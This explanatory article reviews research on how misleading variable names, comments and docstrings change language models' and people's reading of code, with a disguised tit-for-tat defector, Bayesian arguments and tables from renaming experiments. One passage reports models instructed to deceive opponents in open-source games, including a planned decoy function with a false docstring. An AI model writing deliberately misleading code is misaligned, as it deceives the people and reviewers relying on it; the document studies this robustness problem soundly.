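# How misleading names and comments affect language models' reading of code

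## Names, comments and what a program does

Machines run source code, and people read it to learn what it does. To help readers, programmers use ordinary words to name the things a program handles and add comments that explain the instructions. In most cases, a programmer could change these names and comments, or make them false, without changing what the program computes.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from text that includes a great deal of code. The names in that code usually fit what the code does, so a model that relies on them will usually be right. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) note that this reliance may become a weakness when names are poor, missing or deliberately false, and that people increasingly consider models for consequential work such as reviewing code and looking for security flaws. Researchers study the problem by changing the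 words in a program but not its instructions, and measuring how a model's answers change. To follow those experiments, a reader needs to know which words a computer ignores, and the exceptions.

### Identifiers, comments and docstrings

An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a variable, parameter, function or class. The examples below are in Python, where a name can contain letters, digits and underscores but cannot begin with a digit. Names are case-sensitive, so `move` and `Move` are different names. Programmers cannot use Python's reserved words, such as `def` and `return`, as identifiers, according to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation.

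The Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, treats an identifier as a label. According to the *Execution model* chapter of the Python documentation, names refer to objects, and operations such as assignment attach a name to an object. Inside a function, the interpreter records each assignment in a table. When the name appears again, the interpreter looks in that table first, then in the tables of any enclosing functions, and then in the table for the whole file, as the documentation's *More Control Flow Tools* chapter describes. It matches names only by spelling, so a program will still run if a variable named `total` holds a customer's address.

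A comment in Python starts with a hash character and continues to the end of the line. The interpreter ignores comments, except that it uses a comment on the first or second line of a file to determine the file's character encoding if the comment follows a set pattern, such as `# -*- coding: utf-8 -*-`.

*PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), which sets out Python's docstring conventions, defines a docstring as a string (a piece of text in quotation marks) that is the first statement of a module, function, class or method. A docstring does not direct the function's computation, but unlike a comment, it remains available when the program runs. The interpreter stores it as the object's `__doc__` attribute, where documentation tools can collect it and the program itself can use it. *PEP 257* recommends that a script's docstring be usable as its usage message, the text that appears when someone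 starts the script with the wrong arguments. If a script prints its docstring this way, an experimenter who falsifies the docstring also changes the script's output.

The interpreter runs a line such as `print("I will cooperate")` and shows the words on the screen, whereas it ignores comments. A hash character inside quotation marks is part of the string and doesn't begin a comment. A test that adds a false print statement therefore changes the program's output, not just the text around the code, even if the function still returns the same value.

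### One strategy in three versions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version in which both players receive 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 points and the cooperator receives none. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the iterated game, the players play many rounds and can respond to earlier moves.

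A strategy for the iterated game can take the form of a short function that receives the opponent's moves so far and returns the next move. This one defects in every round:

```python
def always_defect(opponent_moves):
    """Defect in every round, whatever the opponent did."""
    # The history plays no part in the choice.
    move = "D"
    return move
```

The second version has neutral names, placeholders that carry no hint of purpose, and neither docstring nor comment:

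```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = "D"
    return var1
```

In the third, the function has a misleading name and a false docstring. The docstring correctly describes tit-for-tat, a well-known cooperative strategy, but the code does something else.

```python
def tit_for_tat(opponent_moves):
    """Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move."""
    move = "D"
    return move
```

Suppose the opponent cooperated in the first round and the second is about to begin. In the first version, the interpreter passes the list `["C"]` to the function as `opponent_moves`. It stores the string `"D"` as `move`, then looks up `move` on the next line and returns `"D"`. With neutral names, the interpreter takes the same steps using `var0` and `var1`. The disguised version has the same names inside the function as the first, and its sentence about copying the opponent is stored in `__doc__`, which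 the function never reads.

No line uses the history either, so changing the history cannot change the result. A real tit-for-tat would need a line such as `return opponent_moves[-1] if opponent_moves else "C"`, where `[-1]` selects the last item in the list.

| Opponent's moves so far | All three versions return | A real tit-for-tat returns |
|---|---|---|
| none | D | C |
| C | D | C |
| C, D | D | D |
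| C, D, C | D | C |

After a round in which the opponent defected, the disguised strategy and a real tit-for-tat both defect, so a test that uses only that history would not expose the disguise. An opponent who trusts the docstring and cooperates for ten rounds expects 30 points but gets none, while the defector collects 50. An opponent who traces the code will defect throughout and get 10.

### Behaviour-preserving renaming and its limits

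Behaviour-preserving renaming, or alpha-renaming, changes an identifier where it is introduced and everywhere that refers to the same thing, so that the program computes exactly what it did before. The new name must not already be in use nearby, or two variables would share it and overwrite each other. The names in the second version above come from such a renaming. Renaming the function to `tit_for_tat` also preserves behaviour, provided that its callers use the new name too.

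Shen and colleagues do not allow changes to the order in which instructions run, the path that values take between them, the operations or the literal values. This is stricter than requiring equal results, since two programs can sort a list by different steps and return the same list. Renaming preserves both the steps and the results. To check that nothing else has changed, the researchers compare the program's abstract syntax tree, the structured form a parser produces from the text, before and after renaming, and allow differences only in the renamed identifiers.

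Renaming fails when something outside the renamed places depends on the spelling, such as when the program looks up a name as a string. Python's built-in function `getattr` takes an object and a string and returns the attribute whose name matches the string, as Real Python's *getattr()* entry explains. If a program contains `getattr(player, "score")`, and someone renames the attribute `score` to `var4` but leaves the string alone, the lookup fails with an error. If the call supplies a default for missing attributes, the program continues with the default, and the mistake is harder to notice.

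Strings also complicate large-scale renaming. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used an automatic tool to replace the identifiers in a collection of Prisoner's Dilemma strategies. They had to repair the lines that assign the two moves to strings before the code would run, and about 2% of the programs still had traces of the strategy's original name inside strings.

External functions are harder to rename. A program that calls `sqrt` from a mathematics library needs that exact name to reach the library's code, so Shen and colleagues leave external names unchanged in their standard procedure. In a separate test, they add a line that gives the external object a new local name, such as `var3 = sqrt`, and use the new name from there on. The program still works, but it is one line longer and the original name still appears once. When a snippet calls a function whose code is elsewhere, the function's name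 may be the reader's best evidence of what it does.

Keyword arguments are the most common trap when renaming parameters in Python. A caller may pass a value by the parameter's name, as in `always_defect(opponent_moves=["C"])`. According to an older tutorial from the Python documentation, a call is invalid if its keyword doesn't match a parameter name. If the parameter is renamed to `var0`, this call fails unless the keyword in the call is renamed too.

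Python also gives meaning to a few spellings. The interpreter defines names with two underscores on each side, such as `__init__` for the method that sets up a new object. Inside a class, it also rewrites names that begin with two underscores but don't end with them. A renaming tool has to leave the first kind unchanged and treat the second with care.

### Tasks that measure comprehension

Researchers cannot observe directly whether a model has understood a program, so they set it a task for which understanding should help. These are the usual ones:

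- Output prediction: given the code and an input, state the result without running the code.
- Input prediction: given the code and a result, find an input that produces it.
- Summarising: describe in a sentence or so what the code does.
- Matching: decide whether a written description fits a piece of code.
- Completing: write the rest of a function from its opening lines.
- Judging correctness: decide whether the code does what its specification requires.
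- Finding a security flaw: decide whether the code has a weakness that an attacker could use.

The disguised defector can be used for most of these kinds of question. For output prediction with the history `["C"]`, the right answer is D, but a reader who relied on the docstring would answer C. For input prediction, every history produces D and none produces C. A summary that says the function copies the opponent is wrong, and so is matching the code to a description of tit-for-tat. The function is incorrect if the specification is tit-for-tat and correct if it is constant defection.

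Researchers also score the tasks differently. They can check an output prediction conclusively by running the code, and Shen and colleagues likewise run tests on completed functions. For summaries, Shen and colleagues measure how much the wording overlaps with a reference description, which is a looser standard. They acknowledge that descriptive names can legitimately make code easier to describe and complete.

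### Open-source games

In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the text of the other player's program before it chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by replacing only their own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) credits this definition to the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced it in 2004. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces the older idea of submitting programs instead of moves to 1984.

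Such games are interesting because they add equilibria. In a single round of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium too. With the payoffs above, two players who both submit CliqueBot get 3 points each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1.

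CliqueBot also shows another limit of behaviour-preserving renaming. If one of the two players renames a single variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though no instruction has changed. This happens because the text of a program is an input in this setting. A program's own text can be an input too, since *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) generally gives each program access to its own source code. Renaming does not change how the disguised defector plays, because it reads neither text. Duclaux and colleagues call this a constant program, one that ignores its input and always plays the same move.

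A player in an open-source game has to judge what the opponent's program will do from text the opponent wrote, and the opponent may profit if the judgment is wrong. The opponent may therefore choose a misleading name on purpose, which can be done without changing how the program plays. In ordinary software, a misleading name is more likely to be a slip or a leftover from an earlier version of the code.

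Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that played games against each other. Each program could inspect its opponent's code during play, and between matches the model that wrote it could read the opponent's previous program. The researchers told some of the models to deceive where it helped, and reminded them that the opponent would see their code, "so you can try to mislead them with your code's logic or presentation". One published plan, for a game about collecting coins on a grid, calls for a decoy function whose docstring describes it as a standard greedy rule, while another function picks the real move. The finished program contains no decoy and no docstring. The prompt that turned plans into code had asked for only the function, without comments.

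## How much a careful reader should rely on names

A function named `tit_for_tat` that always defects gives a reader conflicting evidence. How much the reader should trust the name depends on who wrote it and how much of the logic the reader has understood. Relying heavily on names can be reasonable, so researchers need a standard for deciding when it is an error.

### Why names are usually good evidence

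Much of the work on machine learning for code rests on the naturalness hypothesis. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes this as the idea that software is a form of human communication, that large collections of code have statistical properties similar to ordinary language, and that engineers can use them to build better tools. Programmers repeat themselves and each other, which makes their code predictable. A model that has seen thousands of functions called `reverse` can make a good guess at what the next one does from the name alone.

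*Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017) cites figures that identifiers make up about a third of the tokens (the words and symbols of the code) and about two-thirds of the characters in large open-source projects. It also cites an experiment on word choice in which the probability that two people favoured the same term for the same thing was always below 0.2. So names are informative, but programmers don't choose them in a standard way.

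A model that relies on names may be using a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. If nearly all the names in a benchmark are accurate, a model that reads only the names will score well, and the score won't be enough to tell how the model reached its answers. Geirhos and colleagues point to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners.

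Shen and colleagues ask whether a model adjusts its reliance on names when the names conflict with the code. They don't consider that reliance a fault in itself.

### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change the probability of a claim. It multiplies the claim's odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

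Suppose a reader skims 10,000 functions in an ordinary codebase where 99% of the names are accurate. Suppose also that the logic seems to conflict with 5% of the accurate names, because the reader misunderstands the code or the code is unusual, and with 50% of the misleading ones. An apparent conflict is therefore ten times as likely when the name is misleading.

Of the 9,900 functions with accurate names, 495 seem to the reader to conflict with their names, as do 50 of the 100 with false names. The name is accurate in 495 of these 545 functions, or about 91%. A reader who trusts the name over a hasty impression of the logic will usually be right.

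If the functions come from a source where half the names are false, the reader flags 250 of the 5,000 accurately named functions and 2,500 of the 5,000 misnamed ones. When the logic seems to conflict with the name, the name is therefore accurate only about 9% of the time.

| Share of names that are honest | Odds that a name is true, before reading | Odds after seeing conflicting logic | Probability that the name is true |
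|---|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 in 11 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The reader's skill and the evidence are the same in every row. Trusting the name when it seems to conflict with the code is a sound habit for ordinary code but not for code from an adversary. A model that learned this habit from ordinary code has no basis for dropping it unless its instructions or the code indicate that the source has changed.

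An adversary can also make the logic look innocent. In the source where half the names are false, the reader finds nothing wrong with 4,750 functions that have accurate names and 2,500 that have false ones, so about a third of the functions that pass inspection have false names. The calculation also leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. In a function that handles payments, a 9% chance that the name is false may be reason enough to read every line.

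### When the logic settles the answer

The ten-to-one ratio came from skimming, and closer reading makes it larger. If the logic is 1,000 times more likely when the name is false than when it is true, the name is only about 9% likely to be true, even in the codebase where 99% of names are accurate.

The disguised defector's body returns `"D"` for every history, which no function that really plays tit-for-tat could do. The probability of seeing this body if the name is true is therefore zero, and by Bayes' rule so is the probability that the name is true, whatever share of names are accurate. Someone predicting the output of such a short, complete program should give the name no weight, and a wrong answer that matches the name is an error however reliable names are elsewhere. To check whether names matter less when the code itself gives the answer, Shen and colleagues included a task in which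 nearby code was enough to determine a variable's type, and found that names had a smaller effect there.

Names still help a reader work out what the programmer meant. If a function called `add` subtracts its inputs, its logic determines the output, and only its name suggests that the output is wrong. A reader should therefore follow the logic when predicting the output, but notice conflicts between the name and the logic when looking for bugs.

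Even when a program's code fully determines the answer, a reader may be unable to trace it and be left with uncertain evidence, such as names. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked students to trace a short function that adds up earlier terms of a number sequence. For the input 14, the correct answer is 927, but only one of twelve answers was correct across the versions with original and misleading names. Most of the wrong answers were small numbers or numbers close to the input.

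To tell whether readers lost track of the computation or believed a false name, researchers need a directional test, which checks whether wrong answers move towards what the name suggests. Counting errors does not distinguish the two cases.

### How names affect human programmers

In research on how people understand programs, a "beacon" is a surface feature that helps a reader recognise what code does. It can be a name or a familiar pattern, such as a loop that swaps two elements, which suggests sorting. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) found that beacons differ with the reader's experience, and that novices distinguish very little between areas of a program.

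The *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of program comprehension describes experiments from 1991 in which Susan Wiedenbeck tested true and false beacons, which are surface cues to what a program does. In one, novice and advanced programmers studied programs with the beacons either present or disguised. In another, some programs contained a false beacon. The participants described what each program did, rated their confidence and wrote down what they remembered of the code. Beacons helped them form a first impression and could reduce how much of the program they needed to study, but false beacons tended to mislead them. The advanced programmers relied on beacons more than the novices did, so expertise does not stop readers from relying on them. These results apply to names only indirectly, since a beacon need not be a name.

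Other experiments measured the benefit of accurate names. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) had 72 professional C# developers look for defects in code whose identifiers were letters, abbreviations or whole words. Whole words helped. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the benefit appears only when the task requires a thorough understanding of the code.

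Schankin and colleagues compared short but accurate names with longer, more descriptive ones, for example `input` and `underScore` for text written in the underscore style. In an online experiment, 88 Java developers each saw four 27-line pieces of code through a window that showed seven lines at a time. Two pieces contained a semantic defect, so the code ran but did not do what its author intended, and two contained a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. Each developer saw both naming styles with each kind of error.

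The developers found the semantic defects about 14% faster with the descriptive names, but naming style made no difference for syntax errors. In one defect, a function meant to join words in the style `textInNotation` called `lowercase` where it should have called `capitalize`. A reader can recognise this mistake only by knowing what the function is for, which the descriptive names made clear.

The benefit appeared only among the more experienced developers. Teasley's 1994 study, which the *Extended Online Appendix* also summarises, found the reverse. Meaningless variable names made it harder for novices to understand what a program was for, but had no effect on experienced programmers. The two experiments differ too much to show which is right about experience. Teasley compared meaningful names with nonsense and asked comprehension questions, whereas Schankin and colleagues compared two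 sets of meaningful names and timed a search for defects.

Names may matter most when the logic is hard. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) asked 113 people to read six mathematical functions and give each a meaningful name. Some versions of a function used one long expression, and others broke it into steps with meaningful or meaningless variable names. The version with meaningful names was significantly better than the single expression for only one function, the one that was hardest to understand.

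#### Misleading names against meaningless ones

Avidan and Feitelson's experiment is the closest human counterpart to the renaming tests on language models. They showed nine professional developers from one Israeli company six Java methods from widely used libraries, with each method's name replaced by `xxx`, and asked what each method did. The developers could use pen and paper but could not run the code.

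For each method, a control group saw the original variable names, while the other group first saw single letters in place of all of them. After developers in the second group answered, or after ten minutes, the researchers revealed either the parameter names or the names of the variables inside the method, and later the rest. The researchers measured how long each developer took to reach a correct explanation.

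| Method | Minutes with original variable names | Minutes when starting with single letters |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5 to 8 | 7 to 19 |
| `indexOfAny` | 2 to 7 | 12.5 to 22 |
| `substringsBetween` | 6 to 15 | 15 to 18 |
| `repeat` | 3.5 to 6.5 | 5 to 11 |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5 to 10, but two of four developers answered wrongly | 8 to 12, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one developer gave up after 21 minutes and another answered wrongly | about the same time, all correct |

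The original names gave a statistically significant advantage in the first three methods. In `reverse`, all the developers who started with single-letter names overlooked a `-1` that leaves the last position out of the reversal. They noticed it only after they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`.

The original names in `replaceChars` were misleading. The method takes a text and two strings, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and replaces each character found in the first string with the corresponding character in the second. Given `hello`, `hl` and `jp`, it returns `jeppo`. Three of the four developers in the control group thought at first that it performed an ordinary search and replace, which would leave `hello` unchanged because `hl` does not occur in it. One changed his mind after reading further. In `abbreviateMiddle`, the variable `targetSting` (the typo is in the original) held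 a number, not a string.

The researchers were not looking for bad names, yet they judged the names in three of their six methods to be problematic. Six methods are too few to estimate how common such names are, and most of these names were imprecise rather than completely misleading. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the figure of 99 accurate names in 100 holds for real code.

*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes the misleading names in its experiment as worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet. The design supports a slightly narrower claim, because the developers who started with letters eventually saw the same misleading names. In `replaceChars`, they reached the right answer once the first set of names appeared. They had already spent time on the logic, so reading it before the names may have helped them. The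 groups were also very small, with four developers in the control group for `replaceChars`.

### Giving people and models the same programs

Nguyen and colleagues asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions, using ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, each with fewer than 15 lines. Each function had a version with its original variable names, one with neutral names and one with misleading names. Two further versions rearranged the order of the instructions, which is a different kind of test. The students answered 12 questions in up to 75 minutes without running any code, and never saw two versions of the same function.

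For the misleading version, the researchers drew names at random from other programs, using names from a single subject area within each function. For example, they renamed the function `fibfib` to `smoothArea` and its parameter `n` to `_lastNSecs`. In the other versions the function had a placeholder name, so even the students who saw the original variable names did not see the function's original name, which may be the most useful one.

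Accuracy was 40.5% with the original names, 38.7% with neutral names and 38.0% with misleading names. The difference between original and misleading names is about three answers in 121. But accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two languages. In JavaScript, it fell from 43.3% with the original names to 21.3% with neutral names and 26.2% with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 37.5% with the original names to 52.5% with neutral names and 50.0% with misleading ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty assumptions, but most of these percentages are based on only about 60 answers, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

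The students took about 140 seconds on average with the original names and about a minute longer on the altered versions. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, whereas in most other versions correct answers were quicker. Slow readers also did better on misleading names than on any other version. This fits the idea that people can overcome a false name by tracing the code, but the students chose their own pace, and those who took their time may have differed in other ways.

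Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same 20 functions to seven small language models. They ran each version of each function 25 times, under 21 prompts. The prompts ranged from a plain question to a request for line-by-line simulation, and one limited the answer to 50 tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of the students and of the three models that did best on the original code.

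| Readers | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |

The DeepSeek and SmolLM3 models are reasoning models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Neutral names barely affected them, but misleading names lowered each model's accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python.

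Le and colleagues emphasise that the most experienced students improved under misleading names and that no model did, which they take as a sign that experts rely less on names and more on structure. Those students gave 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones, so four fewer correct answers with the misleading names would have erased the improvement. The students treated as experts were also undergraduates, and in Wiedenbeck's experiments the advanced programmers relied on beacons more than the novices did.

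A human baseline helps show whether misleading names make programs harder for any reader or mainly for models. The students lost little accuracy on average, which suggests that the models' loss reflects how they read and not only how hard the task is. The students did lose accuracy in JavaScript, where the best model also had its largest loss, and this weakens the inference.

The researchers also ranked the tasks by how often people solved them and by how often each model did, then measured how closely the rankings agreed, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 meaning the same order. The four reasoning models scored between 0.30 and 0.47, while the other three scored at most 0.10. Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning agreed most with people, though it answered only 6% of the questions correctly on the original code. Such agreement indicates that people and models find some of the same programs hard, but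 possibly for different reasons.

People and models also differed in how much extra effort they spent. On a separate set of 50 programs, the models' written reasoning for correct answers averaged 911 tokens with original names and 962 with misleading ones, about 6% more. The students took roughly 40% longer on the altered versions. Time and tokens are different measures, but the models did not slow down in the way that seems to have helped the students.

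All the models compared with students had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and came out between 2023 and 2025, so the results do not show how the strongest models of 2026 would compare. The misleading names, such as `smoothArea`, were also unrelated to the programs. They could distract a reader but did not imply a particular wrong output, whereas `tit_for_tat` implies one when the opponent has just cooperated. Neither experiment could therefore establish whether people or models gave the answer that the false name implied.

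## Experiments on matching, describing and completing renamed code

Shen and colleagues tested whether false names pull a model towards a particular wrong answer. They gave one program the names from a second program whose description they also had. If the model's answer about the first program fits the second, the names have probably misled it. The researchers call their framework Face/Off because the program's "face" changes while its behaviour stays the same.

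### Four versions of each program

Each program appears under four sets of names:

- Original names, which the programmer chose.
- Similar names, which are natural-looking alternatives close in meaning. The researchers picked them with CodeBERT, a small language model for code from 2020.
- Neutral names, such as `func0` and `var1`.
- Borrowed names, which come from a randomly chosen program, the donor.

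To assign borrowed names, the researchers match identifiers by kind and by order of appearance. The function takes the name of the donor's function, its first parameter takes the name of the donor's first parameter, and so on. If the donor were a function that reverses a piece of text, the constant defector from the Prisoner's Dilemma might become:

```python
def reverse(text):
    result = "D"
    return result
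```

The comparison of syntax trees confirms that only the names differ. Where the automatic renaming failed, the researchers finished it by hand, so every version covers the same 600 programs from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions and their documentation. They also changed the function's original name in the 2 of 600 descriptions that contained it, so that the descriptions wouldn't reveal the name.

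They did not check that each donor's purpose differed from the original program's, so some borrowed names may fit by chance, which would make the measured effect smaller. They also did not directly measure how misleading the names were. Le and colleagues did measure this in their own experiment, and found that their misleading names were much further in meaning from the originals than the names in their ordinary renaming.

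### Results on four tasks

In the matching task, half the programs come with their own description and half with a description of something else, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. Shen and colleagues gave the task to four models, with two worked examples in each prompt.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Neutral names | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27% | 71.46% | 67.61% | 57.16% |
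| Llama 3 70B | 93.96% | 91.77% | 87.56% | 70.61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52% | 86.58% | 85.26% | 73.08% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.26% | 84.65% | 79.73% | 67.89% |

GPT-4o-mini lost about 4 points with similar names, 9 with neutral names and 20 with borrowed ones. Borrowed names were also worst for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the order of the other two is less certain, because the researchers give 71.46% as its score for similar names in one place and for neutral names in another.

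Most of the loss came from models rejecting true descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.51% of them with the original names and 39.18% with borrowed names, while it still rejected 96.59% of the false ones. These rejections may not all be mistakes. A cautious reader might reject a description saying that a function called `reverse` always defects, because something is plainly wrong with the pair. Many CodeSearchNet functions also call code that the model cannot see, which gives it more reason to rely on names.

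For code search, a model converts a written query and each program into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the programs by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, scaled so that a model gets 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 scored 91.48 with the original names, 72.15 with neutral names and 47.21 with borrowed ones. CodeBERT had the largest drop between original and borrowed names, from 93.05 to 37.06. GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also uses information about how values move between variables, fell from 93.98 to 45.82.

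#### Summaries and the problem of shared words

All eight models that wrote one-sentence summaries of code scored lowest when the code had borrowed names. The score, ROUGE-L, has a maximum of 100 and depends on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference description. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 17.81 to 13.73.

These drops in score are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the code. In *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024) found that a model's score on an example often depends on how many word fragments the code shares with the reference description. Most of the shared fragments are in the function's name, which the description often resembles. Renaming therefore removes words that would have earned points, even if the model understands the program. Adding other measures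 helps little, because they also found that the common ones rise and fall together.

In a side experiment, Shen and colleagues found that the summary score depends little on a program's logic. They shuffled all the words and symbols in each program, so the code could not run, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to summarize it. The summaries scored 15.04, compared with 14.97 for intact programs with neutral names and 18.75 for the originals.

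#### Completing a function

Completion avoids the problem of shared words because tests can show whether a completed function works. Each model received a function's opening line and the first part of its body. The problems came from HumanEval, a public set of short programming exercises. The table shows how often each model's first attempt passed the tests.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Neutral names | Borrowed names |
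|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93% | 61.42% | 65.35% | 55.51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20% | 52.28% | 58.26% | 40.94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22% | 83.07% | 89.37% | 57.48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.19% | 76.38% | 83.85% | 73.22% |

All four models did better with neutral names than with similar ones, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also did better with neutral names than with the originals. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that a similar name can bring in associations of its own, which a placeholder doesn't.

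Every model still did worst with borrowed names, but following them is easier to excuse here than in the case of the disguised defector, whose full code is visible. A model that has seen only half a function has to guess what the other half should do, and the function's name is reasonable evidence. Models may also have seen HumanEval's problems in training, and the original names could help them recall a solution. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect both the scores and the apparent sensitivity to names.

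### Choosing between the true description and the donor's

The directional test uses the same programs with a different question. The model sees the code, its true description and the description of the donor program, and chooses between the two descriptions. When the code has borrowed names, the wrong description is always that of the program the names came from. A model that relied only on the names would score close to 0%, and one that ignored them and read the rest of the code correctly would score close to 100%.

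| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Replacing the original names with neutral ones made no difference to GPT-4o-mini, so it had enough information to choose correctly without them. When the names came from another program instead, it chose that program's description in about 24% of cases. Losing the original names cannot explain this, because the neutral version had lost them too. This is the study's strongest evidence that false names mislead models. It doesn't depend on a word-overlap score, and it avoids the ambiguity of the matching task, because a model that notices the conflict still has to decide which description fits the code.

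GPT-3.5-turbo's 52.39% is close to chance. The model may have been guessing, or it may have followed the names on some programs and the code on others. Its accuracy also fell by 11 points with neutral names, so it was the only one of the four that needed the original names to choose well.

A model may score well on programs with neutral names without tracing the logic, because these programs keep the names of external functions, and a call to something like `sqrt` is a strong clue to what a program does. Shen and colleagues tested this with a separate procedure that renames external functions and adds a line to the program. For a fair comparison, they added a similar but useless line to the ordinary neutral-name programs. In the matching task, renaming the external functions lowered the four models' accuracy by a further 2 to 4 points, with GPT-4o-mini falling from 79.34% to 75.51%. The useless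 line alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on programs with their original names from 78.27% to 64.00%.

The researchers also tested whether borrowed names shifted the summaries toward the donor's description. Under borrowed names, summaries were closer to the donor's description than to a random one, but closest to the true description. This result has the same weakness as the other summary scores, because a summary that describes the logic correctly but repeats a borrowed parameter name would also be closer to the donor's description.

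#### A completion that followed the name

GPT-3.5-turbo followed misleading names in one of its completions. The original function, `mean_absolute_deviation`, calculates how far the numbers in a list lie from their average, and the first line of its body calculates that average. The model completed it correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. With borrowed names, the function was called `even_odd_count` and its first line stored the average in a variable called `even_count`. The model then wrote code to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference between the counts.

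Shen and colleagues say they left the problem descriptions out of the prompt, but the input in this example includes a sample call that returns 1.0 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The model's function returns 0 for that list, because it contains two even numbers and two odd ones. The sample call and the line that calculates an average were both evidence against the meaning the name suggested, but the model still wrote a function that matched the name.

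In another version, the researchers swapped the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation` within the program. The model returned the variable called `mean_absolute_deviation`, which now held the average. The researchers chose these examples from programs the model had completed correctly under the original names, and they do not claim to know how often such errors happen.

### Which names matter most

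Shen and colleagues compared kinds of identifier by changing one name at a time and scoring the summaries. The average score was 16.78 after they replaced a function's name, 18.49 after a parameter's and 19.03 after a local variable's. Function names had the largest effect although they appeared only about once per program, compared with about three times for parameters. Part of this effect may come from the scoring, because reference descriptions often resemble function names.

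Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, found the same order in an earlier experiment on code search, where the score does not depend on the wording of an answer. They replaced names in Java and Python programs with random strings and trained a separate copy of GraphCodeBERT on each renamed version of the data.

| Java names replaced with random strings | Search score (mean reciprocal rank) |
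|---|---|
| None | 70.36 |
| Names of called functions | 69.84 |
| Variable names | 67.73 |
| Names of the functions themselves | 60.89 |
| All three kinds | 17.42 |

The three separate falls add up to about 13 points, but replacing all the names at once caused a fall of 53. Names in a program seem to repeat much of the same information, so a model that loses one kind of name can still use the others. An experiment that changes a single name may therefore greatly understate how much a model relies on names.

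### Earlier tests on small code models

Renaming was already a common test for code models before Face/Off. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that use metamorphic testing, which changes a program without changing its behaviour and checks whether a model's answer stays the same. Researchers do not need to know the correct answer, because any change in the answer counts as a failure. The method can reveal that a model is unstable, but it is not a directional test.

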